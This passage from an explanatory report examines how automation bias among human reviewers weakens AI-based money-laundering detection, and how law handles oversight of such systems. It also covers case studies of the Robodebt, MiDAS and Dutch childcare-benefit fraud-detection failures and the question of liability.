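It matters that most of these participants were not professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Where experts worked on tasks that matched their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military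 academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy items, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from being misled by an AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also mentions a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. But bank analysts know their work and have reasons to do it well, so they probably make fewer errors than students in a simulator. How much better they do likely depends on how closely money-laundering review resembles the realistic tasks on which experts did well.

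### Why money-laundering alerts are hard to review

Most alerts an analyst reviews are false alarms. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, the better model raised 8,592 alerts, of which only 600 concerned launderers. Suppose the bank adds a tool that labels 6,000 of those alerts "low risk", and that 300 of the 600 launderers are among them. The label is right 95% of the time, about as often as Skitka's aid. If an analyst closes every alert with that label, a manager who looks only at the proportion of correct decisions will think the analyst is excellent.

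The analyst is also unlikely to find out about the mistakes, because a launderer whose alert was wrongly closed has no reason to report the error. Without feedback, the analyst cannot easily learn which of the tool's judgements to distrust, and a few hundred harmless alerts in a row may seem to confirm that its labels are reliable.

Generative AI adds another difficulty because the analyst may read a well-written summary of the case before looking at any transactions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. A summary might describe the student's eleven payers correctly but leave out that one of them appears in an older fraud case. The analyst would then have no particular reason to open the older file, which would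 lead to an omission error in a case recorded as reviewed by a person.

Skitka's students often followed the aid even though the right answer was on their screen, while the bank's analyst may have to search three systems to find it. Even a careful reviewer of alerts cannot catch the 400 launderers the model never flagged.

Experiments on anti-money-laundering analysts are hard to find, so nobody can say with much confidence how often they defer to the system. OCBC's trial doesn't show this either, because the bank did not compare its analysts with others who judged the same alerts without seeing the model's explanations.

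### How deference can cancel out a better model

A bank reports a launderer only if the system raises an alert and the reviewer then escalates it. So:

share of launderers reported = recall × chance that the reviewer escalates a true alert

| | Recall | Chance of escalation | Launderers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, careful review | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Model, careful review | 60% | 90% | 54% |
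| Model, reviewers defer to the label | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The model doubles the share of launderers the bank reports when reviewers are careful, but raises it by only three percentage points when they defer to the system. If the chance of escalation fell below 45%, the bank would report fewer launderers than it did under the old rules, even though the model has twice the recall of those rules.

The rate can drop to 50% even if reviewers are careless only with alerts labelled "low risk". Suppose they escalate 90% of the launderers in the alerts labelled "high risk" but only 10% of those in the alerts labelled "low risk". If the launderers are split evenly between the two labels, reviewers escalate 50% of them overall, and 90% of those they miss are in the "low risk" alerts.

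These numbers are invented, and a real fall might be much smaller. But a bank that tests only its model would miss even a large fall, because the loss happens after the model has produced its output. The validators would find that the model's recall had doubled and approve the system.

### When the savings come out of checking

Banks often justify AI partly by the analysts' time it saves, and this can undermine the review meant to make it safe. At an hour per alert, the model in the example cuts review time from 20,280 hours to 8,592. If the bank also halves the time per alert, it needs only 4,296 hours, about a fifth of the original total. HSBC reported cuts of roughly these sizes in false alerts and investigation time.

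Investigations can get faster without getting worse, for example when software collects in two minutes the documents that an analyst used to spend half an hour finding. But if the analyst is faster because the summary seems good enough, the bank has saved money by giving up some of its checking. HSBC's figure for average investigation time does not separate the two. If the bank in the example had instead kept all its analysts, each alert could have had more than two hours of attention.

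The safety case for the model may rest on a trial in which analysts had an hour per alert and escalated 90% of the true ones. If the bank then halves that time, nobody knows whether the 90% still holds. A shorter review makes each correction relatively more burdensome for the analyst, and people in the 2,784-person experiment corrected less when correcting was more burdensome. Published figures on how many alerts an AML analyst handles in a day, before and after a bank adopts AI, would help show how common such cuts in review time are. HKMA's published case studies report time savings but not each analyst's workload.

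Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, describes similar pressures on people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him saying that they are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), which looks at child welfare, finds that public agencies are adopting language models to do more with fewer resources. An agency with that motive will find it hard not to cut the staff time for review.

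### What European law asks of the reviewer

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, explicitly addresses automation bias. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the output too much. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and it allows exceptions to this requirement.

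Most anti-money-laundering systems fall outside this article. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), the European Commission says that such systems are high-risk only if the bank also uses them to judge creditworthiness. A system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk, even though a human case handler takes over, because the flag itself can delay or suspend a payment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the high-risk duties for these uses until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

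Where Article 14 does apply, it may be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias affected the outcome, because showing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. It suggests that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. The paper's abstract adds that the Act concentrates on the provider and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Skitka's training result supports that criticism, because students who had learned about both errors followed a third fewer wrong instructions but were no better at noticing what the aid had left out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also argues that effective oversight is hard to assess with traditional compliance tests.

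The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the new anti-money-laundering rulebook, will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76 lets banks make decisions based on AI on three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its checks on customers. Customers must be able to get an explanation of a decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a suspicious activity report. And there must be "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer, to ensure that these decisions are accurate and appropriate.

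The list does not include closing an alert or deciding not to file a report. It therefore protects customers against commission errors, such as the closure of an honest student's account, much more than it protects the public against omission errors. It gives some protection against omission errors, because a person would have to intervene if a "low risk" label led the bank to reduce its checks on a customer. The regulation also requires banks to assess transactions against every relevant fact they know, so a bank that let software close alerts while ignoring its own older files could be in breach. Banks that share information in a partnership may pass on AI-generated findings only if the process had "adequate human oversight". But Article 76 does not specify how much time or evidence a person needs for an intervention to count as meaningful, and a hurried analyst who clicks "agree" could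 at least claim to have intervened.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys about 40 policies and argues that such rules can do harm. It finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when critics object. On this view, a weak reviewer is worse than none, since without one the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself.

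Green would move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green wrote about governments, and a public vote on each bank's monitoring model would be impractical, partly because money launderers could use the published details to avoid detection, but a supervisor could quite easily ask banks for the same evidence.

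The reply to Green is that human review sometimes works very well. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ran an AI-assisted research process 280 times. AI agents working without constraints made critical failures in 72% of runs. The rate fell to 16% when the researchers added three points at which a person had to decide and used ordinary software for the data handling and statistics. Another experiment, of 80 runs, suggested that the human decisions and the software each helped. Removing the people because they are fallible would probably have made the process worse.

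Zhu and Wang's reviewers had an easier job than an AML analyst, though. When seven runs in ten contain a serious failure, a reviewer who looks will soon find one. Of the 6,000 "low risk" alerts, 19 out of 20 contain nothing to find. Zhu and Wang's result shows that human checks can be worth having, but a bank has to measure its own reviewers' success rate rather than assume it will match theirs.

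### Remedies that a bank can test

The chance of escalation is much easier to measure than recall, because a bank can create its own test cases. It can take the pattern of a confirmed mule account, change the details, attach a "low risk" label and put the case in the normal queue. Airport security does something similar when software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a harmless bag. If analysts escalated 10 of 20 test cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 73%, which is wide but rules out the 90% the bank had relied on. The bank would not have to wait years for confirmed launderers, but it would have to remove the fake cases before anyone reported them to the police. It would also have to make them realistic, because analysts who learn to spot the fakes will seem much better at catching real cases than they are.

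To counter the anchoring, a bank can have the analyst look at the transactions and the customer's profile and record a provisional view before seeing the score and the summary. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people who decide before seeing an AI's recommendation rely on it less. Deciding first takes more time, because the analyst has to do the work that the summary was meant to save, so a bank may want to require it only for a random share of cases or for the most serious types of crime.

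Explanations are a less dependable remedy, although regulators often ask for them. According to the same research summary, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An analyst can check an explanation that links each statement to the transaction behind it, whereas a label such as "unusual payment pattern" may only make the score more persuasive.

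A second reviewer helps only if the two people can make different mistakes. Skitka's pairs shared one screen and one aid, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. In a blind second review, the second analyst sees neither the label nor the first analyst's decision. Suppose the bank gives all 6,000 "low risk" alerts to blind reviewers who escalate 90% of the launderers among them. Together, the first and second reviewers would escalate about 273 of the 300 launderers, and the share of all launderers reported would return to 54%. The bank would have to mix in other alerts, or the second reviewers would soon work out that every alert they receive is labeled "low risk".

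Those blind reviews would take 6,000 hours at an hour each, on top of 8,592 hours for the first reviews. The total of 14,592 hours is still 28% less than the old rules needed. The bank would keep the better detection and some of the savings, but it would have to give up its plan to manage with a fifth of the hours.

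## Automated fraud detection in tax and benefits

Governments also buy detection systems to use on the public. A tax or benefit agency orders the system, runs it and usually keeps the money it recovers, and the people it checks can't take their tax return or benefit claim elsewhere. Some agencies have paid for the system by cutting the hours that staff spend checking, which banks may also be tempted to do.

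The share of tax administrations that said they used AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, when another 24% were introducing it, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). Finding fraud and evasion is the most common purpose. Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that 79% of the OECD members that use AI apply it to enforcement and compliance. In Greece, for example, software compares satellite images to find buildings and swimming pools that owners have not declared. These percentages count agencies, so an agency that uses AI to rank a few audits counts as much as one that uses it to screen every return.

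### American tax enforcement with fewer people

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, counts 43 that dealt with tax compliance and fraud, 18 of them in operation. Most of these give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides what to do. Two fraud tools act automatically. One holds back a refund when a return looks like identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards. The other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft.

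In October 2025, the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA, 2025) wrote that Treasury leaders thought AI would help offset workforce cuts and improve tax collection. A year later, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 and that the total was mostly unchanged despite more than 4,000 new hires. The cuts also affected staff who build AI. One research unit told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time, and the IRS had no plan for replacing their skills.

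IRS audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as thousands of auditors and other staff left, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The drop suggests that the agency let its auditors go before it had anything to replace them. It doesn't prove that AI failed, since most of the compliance tools were still in development.

A tax agency should be able to judge its models far better than a bank can. An audit ends with a finding, and the IRS records the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. Subtracting that rate from 100% approximates precision. The IRS also audits some returns at random, so unlike most banks, it can estimate how much it misses.

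*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the models the IRS uses to select returns from individuals, mid-sized companies and large partnerships for audit. The models are unsupervised, so they do not learn from the results of past audits. This keeps them from copying past auditors' habits, but unsupervised models did much worse than supervised ones in the BIS's simulation of money laundering. TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for showing whether the models beat its earlier methods. IRS management estimated that automating one sorting task, which freed 14 employees to do audits, could produce $26.1 million a year in extra tax assessments. That figure measures the value of 14 more auditors, not how well the software sorts returns.

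The IRS agreed to measure performance, subject to staffing. In September 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the inspector general had found inconsistent tracking of data-quality checks for the agency's high-impact models. By then the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

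In November an IRS official said the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases. According to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), the plan is for existing models to flag and sort the returns, the agent to assemble the case, and a person to decide. That person would face the same difficulty as a bank analyst reading a fluent summary.

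### An order to move faster, and its exceptions

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has explicitly pressed federal agencies to adopt AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sent on 3 April 2025, tells agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI and remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. Larger agencies must also publish a strategy within 180 days. The memorandum covers only how federal agencies run themselves, so banks and state governments do not have to follow it. It does not order agencies to use AI for any particular task.

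The same memorandum sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services and deciding penalties over benefits. The list doesn't include tax audits, although some uses of AI in audits would meet the general definition. A system that meets the definition is high-impact even if a human reviews its output.

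Before an agency deploys such a system, it has to test it, write an impact assessment that compares it with the existing process, and have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment. A named official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

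An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these conditions for a specific system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risk overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has lost a quarter of its staff and has a filing season to get through could be tempted to use the second ground. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the previous administration's memorandum also allowed waivers, but that the explicit duty to disclose them is new.

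Pilots are also exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. The agency should let people opt out where possible, but it is hard to see how that would work in fraud detection, because the people an agency most wants to examine would be the first to opt out.

Oversight depends heavily on the chief AI officer, whose job is also to promote AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk says these officers should be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The responsible official at the IRS must likewise both promote AI adoption and oversee its risks.

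### Britain turns to the banks

HMRC, the British tax authority, has used a system called Connect since 2010 to compare tax returns with information from banks, property records and other sources. The larger recent change is in benefits, where the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act became law on 2 December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Banks and EMIs Face Detailed New Information and Account Direct Deduction Obligations* explains that, under the Act, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can send a bank an "eligibility verification notice", which requires it to check accounts against criteria for a benefit, and a "direct deduction order", which requires it to take money from an account to repay a debt.

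Ministers said the government's new powers should save £1.5 billion by 2030, as part of wider action meant to save £14.6 billion by 2031 (UK Government, *Fraudsters face tougher action as Government gains new powers*). The account checks and a requirement for an independent review of them took legal effect in early February 2026 under the UK Government's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025).

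The Act does not require banks to use AI, and a bank can find accounts with savings above a benefit's limit by running an ordinary database query. Such a query can still flag someone wrongly, for example when the money belongs to a relative who shares the account. If banks checked five million claimants and wrongly flagged 1% of them, DWP would have 50,000 innocent people to clear.

The charity Child Poverty Action Group warned in its *PAFER Bill report stage briefing* (2025) that families risk hardship and destitution when DWP suspends or wrongly cuts their benefits because of an investigation. It also objected that DWP could take repayments from accounts without applying to a court. Big Brother Watch's *What do the Government’s bank spying powers mean for me?* (2025) says that more than 240,000 people signed its petition against the checks. The government says it will take money directly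 from people who can afford to repay but refuse. That answers part of the objection about deductions, but a wrongly flagged claimant needs protection earlier, before anyone has established that there is a debt.

### Robodebt: an average treated as evidence

Australia's government wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and in 2015 it budgeted for savings of well over A$1 billion. The benefits agency already compared the earnings people reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, an officer would usually investigate and could ask the employer for pay records. The new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, removed most of that work. The agency instead asked the person to explain the difference, and if they didn't or couldn't, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from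 the result.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then stops work and claims a benefit for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real test), the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$350 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$4,550.

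Income averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but they are not typical benefit claimants. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later Royal Commission, pointed out that averaging worked especially badly for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

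Legal advice should have stopped the scheme before it started. Lawyers at the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging alone did not fit the legislation, but the proposal went ahead without a change in the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies, none of which ended the scheme. The agency was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers on their files often lapsed. Some of the work went to private debt collectors.

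The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. That month, the Federal Court declared a debt unlawful in a case the government had conceded.

According to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*, the scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them and collected or sought almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 but does not explain how it counted them. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

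In 2020 the government agreed to settle a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The commission's evidence prompted the claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

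Robodebt averaged people's income by division and used no learned model, though it is often presented as an AI scandal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview kept by Australia's banking supervisor, also puts income averaging at the centre of the scheme.

### Michigan: fraud by default

In October 2013, Michigan replaced its unemployment computer system with MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. The state wanted to catch more fraud with fewer people, and the unemployment agency cut roughly a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When it found a discrepancy, it could send questions, evaluate the answers, issue a finding of fraud against the claimant and begin collecting the money without anyone reading the file.

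In 2019, a federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks, repeating Robodebt's error on a smaller scale. A man who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have had wages in March. The system then sent such claimants multiple-choice questions about whether they had intended to mislead the agency, often to online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system treated the silence as fraud.

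Under Michigan law, that finding required the claimant to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their refund, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. The penalties went into a state fund that grew from a few million dollars to well over $100 million.

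The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants had sued and federal officials had intervened. It then reviewed its decisions and reversed 93% of the fraud findings in the first 22,427 automated cases, which is the figure most accounts quote. The complete review, published in 2017, covered 40,195 automated cases and reversed about 85%. A reversal withdrew the accusation of fraud, but some of those claimants had still been overpaid through a mistake.

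The review also covered 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, and the agency reversed 44% of the findings in these cases. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although they may simply have handled a different mix of cases. But 44% is still a terrible error rate. Employees using the same wage data and definition of fraud could easily repeat the system's mistakes, even without automation bias. Across both groups, about 44,000 of 62,784 people had wrongly been found to have committed fraud.

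Michigan refunded about $21 million. It fought the claimants' lawsuit for years, until the state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, nine years after MiDAS went live.

MiDAS mostly followed decision trees that people had written. Under one such rule, a claimant who did not respond within ten days was found guilty of fraud. The wider project included fraud analytics software, which may be why MiDAS appears on lists of AI failures, but there is no good evidence that a learned model produced the false findings.

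### The Netherlands: a learned model and an unforgiving law

The Dutch case did involve machine learning. In 2013 the Netherlands learned that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits they were not entitled to. Parliament demanded a tougher approach, and the government expected the money recovered to cover the cost of new anti-fraud work.

The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, used a risk-classification model to choose applications for closer checks. Staff trained it on past applications that they had judged correct or incorrect. It gave new applications a score and sent the riskiest to an official, who generally couldn't see why the score was high. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it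 fined the administration €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

Other accusations started with officials. In 2014 a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, before establishing whether any individual parent had done anything wrong. Officials elsewhere made lists of suspected fraudsters and searched by nationality. The risk model had not selected these parents, so even a perfect model would not have protected them.

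The worst damage came after selection. The administration interpreted the benefits law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove part of the year's childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €500 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. Officials usually refused an affordable repayment plan to parents they decided had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019.

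The national ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in 2017. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept investigating, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000, though many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

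| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Fixed averaging formula | Fixed decision rules, including averaging by quarter | Learned risk model for some checks; human suspicion for others |
| Final decision | Mostly automated unless the person produced records | Automated in about 40,000 cases | Made by officials |
| What made an error worse | People had to disprove debts from years earlier | Silence counted as fraud; penalty of four times the debt | Repayment of the whole benefit |
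| Main redress | Debts cancelled; settlements in 2020 and 2025 | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

### How much of the harm came from the tool

A rough formula helps to separate the tool from the law around it:

wrongful debt = cases opened × share that are wrong × average debt in a wrong case × share never corrected

Software mainly changes the number of cases and the share of them that are wrong. Robodebt increased the number of cases from about 20,000 a year under the manual process to as many as 20,000 a week, and income averaging made a large share of them wrong. Officials could have made the same error by hand, but making it as often would have taken them decades. The automation was harmful because it was fast and replaced an inquiry that would have exposed the error.

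Law and policy set the other two terms. In Michigan, the statutory penalty multiplied each false overpayment by five. In the Dutch example, full recovery turned a €500 gap in the paperwork into a €10,000 debt. A model that identified every parent with incomplete paperwork, and no one else, would have left more parents with ruinous debts. The Dutch tool was discriminatory, which is a serious harm in itself, but a fairer one would mostly have changed which families suffered.

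The last term depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. All three governments required people to disprove an accusation with documents they might not have, such as payslips from a job they had left five years before. The people least able to do this were often poor, ill or moving house. An agency that counts unanswered letters as confirmed cases will also overestimate its system's accuracy.

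A savings target affects all four terms. It rewards opening cases and discourages correcting them, because each correction reduces the savings the government has already promised. The targets came from ministers and budgets, so replacing the software would not have removed them. Most benefit agencies have savings targets and few have produced a Robodebt, so targets alone do not explain such scandals. In these cases the target coincided with a weak method and an obstacle to appeal.

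The Dutch model would probably have counted as high-impact AI under M-25-21. But OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so a federal agency could build an averaging formula without triggering any of the memorandum's high-impact requirements. The agency would still have to respect constitutional due process and the laws on benefits, but Michigan's claimants had those protections too, and waited years for a court to enforce them. It would be better to base the requirements on what a decision can do to a person, whether the system uses a neural network or simple arithmetic.

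### Where automated detection works

Fraud and evasion are expensive too. TIGTA cites an estimate that Americans failed to pay $688 billion of their 2021 taxes voluntarily and on time, including $542 billion from under-reporting. The total includes honest mistakes. GAO estimated that US unemployment programmes lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud during the pandemic, when states rushed out payments with weak identity checks. Much of the money went to organised criminals using stolen identities, and some of the victims had trouble getting their own benefits.

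The most encouraging figures come from customs inspections in Paraguay. The International Growth Centre, an economics research network, describes an algorithm that concentrates inspections on risky shipments. Results suggest that inspectors would find fraud in 73% of the shipments they open, up from 18%, with about 70% fewer full inspections. For every 1,000 inspections under the old method, inspectors found 180 frauds and opened 820 legitimate shipments. With the algorithm, they would make about 300 inspections, find about 219 frauds and open about 81 legitimate shipments. They would therefore find about a fifth more frauds while opening about 90% fewer legitimate shipments.

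This tool selects a container, and an inspector then looks inside. A false positive delays the importer, but the inspector discovers the mistake the same day. Officials in Greece can likewise check for a swimming pool by visiting the house or looking at another photograph. In both cases the agency can check the flag against something other than the data that produced it. Robodebt's averaging had no such step. Payslips could have provided one, but it was left to claimants to produce them.

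In another comparison that IGC cites, however, tax inspectors' own selections uncovered larger amounts of evasion than the algorithm's did, and firms were less positive about the audits that the algorithm had chosen. Inspectors may have known things about local businesses that were not in the data. An agency that dismisses its inspectors when it buys the model would lose this knowledge and could no longer check whether inspectors choose better than the model.

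The US Treasury reported in October 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion from fraud involving government cheques in one year. The recoveries are probably real, because a forged cheque leaves physical and banking records that investigators can examine. However, the Treasury published no error rate. Hardly any government publishes the share of automated accusations that survive an independent appeal in which the agency bears the burden of proof, though that figure would settle most arguments about these systems. Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because if only one wrongly accused person in ten appeals, nine errors will remain in the agency's files for each one that an appeal corrects.

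The IRS's refund hold is a more modest form of automation. The system can hold a refund immediately, because money sent to a thief is hard to recover, but the hold is temporary and an employee decides whether to release the money. A long delay is still serious for a family that needs the refund to pay rent. The design is therefore safe only to the extent that the IRS has enough employees to review held refunds promptly, which depends on how many it has let go.

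### What carries over to banks

A bank can easily repeat Robodebt's mistake of treating annual income as if it were earned evenly through the year. If its monitoring divides a customer's declared annual income by twelve and flags months that exceed the result, a fruit picker who earns most of her money in two months will look suspicious every harvest. A machine-learning model given several years of her payments may do better, unless it was trained on reports from analysts who habitually reported seasonal workers.

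Another common danger is that people do not reply when asked for an explanation. The student with HK$240,000 in her account may not answer her bank's questions about the payments because the message went to an old email address. An analyst with time can telephone her, but a bank that has promised its board large savings may prefer to let software restrict the account after ten days. She would then be in much the same position as Michigan's claimants, although the bank could not charge her a penalty or take her next tax refund.

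The performance figures that Nigeria's central bank collects could encourage this, because a bank can improve them without catching more criminals, just as an agency can improve its savings figure by claiming debts that people don't owe. But a bank earns nothing from filing a suspicious activity report, whereas Michigan collected a penalty for every finding of fraud. Banks usually want to avoid blame and cost, which pushes them to close accounts and report too much, and they would rarely gain from inventing a debt.

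Bank customers also have some protections that benefit claimants lack. They can often open an account elsewhere, and an outside supervisor can inspect the bank's files, while the Australian and Dutch agencies answered largely to ministers who wanted the savings. Switching banks helps less if other banks use similar models or can see that the first one closed the account.

The greatest difference is that banks' mistakes are harder to discover, which makes their case worse. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal became public because people received letters demanding money, knew the demands were wrong and found others with the same letter. The law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her for suspected laundering. If it closes her account, it may give no reason, and any right she has to challenge the closure seldom extends to the report. A model that wrongly reported 40,000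 people could therefore run for years without any of the victims coming to public attention.

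## Who is responsible when an encouraged system fails

Suppose the student with HK$240,000 in her account really was collecting money for a group trip. Her bank's model gives her a high risk score, an analyst agrees, and the bank reports her and closes the account. The same month, the model gives low risk scores to 60 mule accounts, and a gang moves HK$90 million of stolen money through them. The bank bought the model from a vendor after its supervisor told banks that AI works better than fixed rules.

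The table shows who usually bears the consequences, though the details vary by country.

| | Wrongly closed account | Missed laundering network |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or scam victims | The student bears most of the cost and can complain about the bank or sue it | Victims bear whatever nobody refunds and seldom win in court |
| Vendor | Owes the student nothing under its contract with the bank | May owe the bank damages, usually up to a cap |
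| Bank | May pay for careless treatment, but the law protects its report | Pays fines and repair costs, and in some countries refunds |
| Named senior manager | Seldom faces a penalty | Risks a fine or a ban for failing to take reasonable steps |
| Analyst | Risks discipline at work | Risks discipline at work, and prosecution for knowingly helping |
| Supervisor | Normally immune from damages | Normally immune from damages |

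The vendor has the least to lose, although it knows the most about how the model works. Software contracts commonly cap damages, often at about a year's fees. If the bank pays HK$5 million a year under such a contract, it can recover no more than that, even if the missed network costs it HK$50 million in repairs and penalties. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose bank had closed their account.

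Financial supervisors often cannot penalise a software company directly. Britain gives regulators powers over outside firms critical to the financial sector, including AI and cloud providers, but only after the government designates each firm. By January 2026, more than a year after this regime began, the government had designated none, according to Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services*.

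The victims of the missed network will also struggle to recover their money in court. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into sending £700,000 abroad, and she argued that her bank should have stopped her. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to refuse a payment its customer has clearly authorised. The gang's victims probably weren't customers of the bank that held the mule accounts, which makes a claim against it even harder. American courts generally hold that the Bank Secrecy Act gives victims no right to sue. Britain's refund rules let many scam victims recover money without suing, but Hong Kong has no general equivalent.

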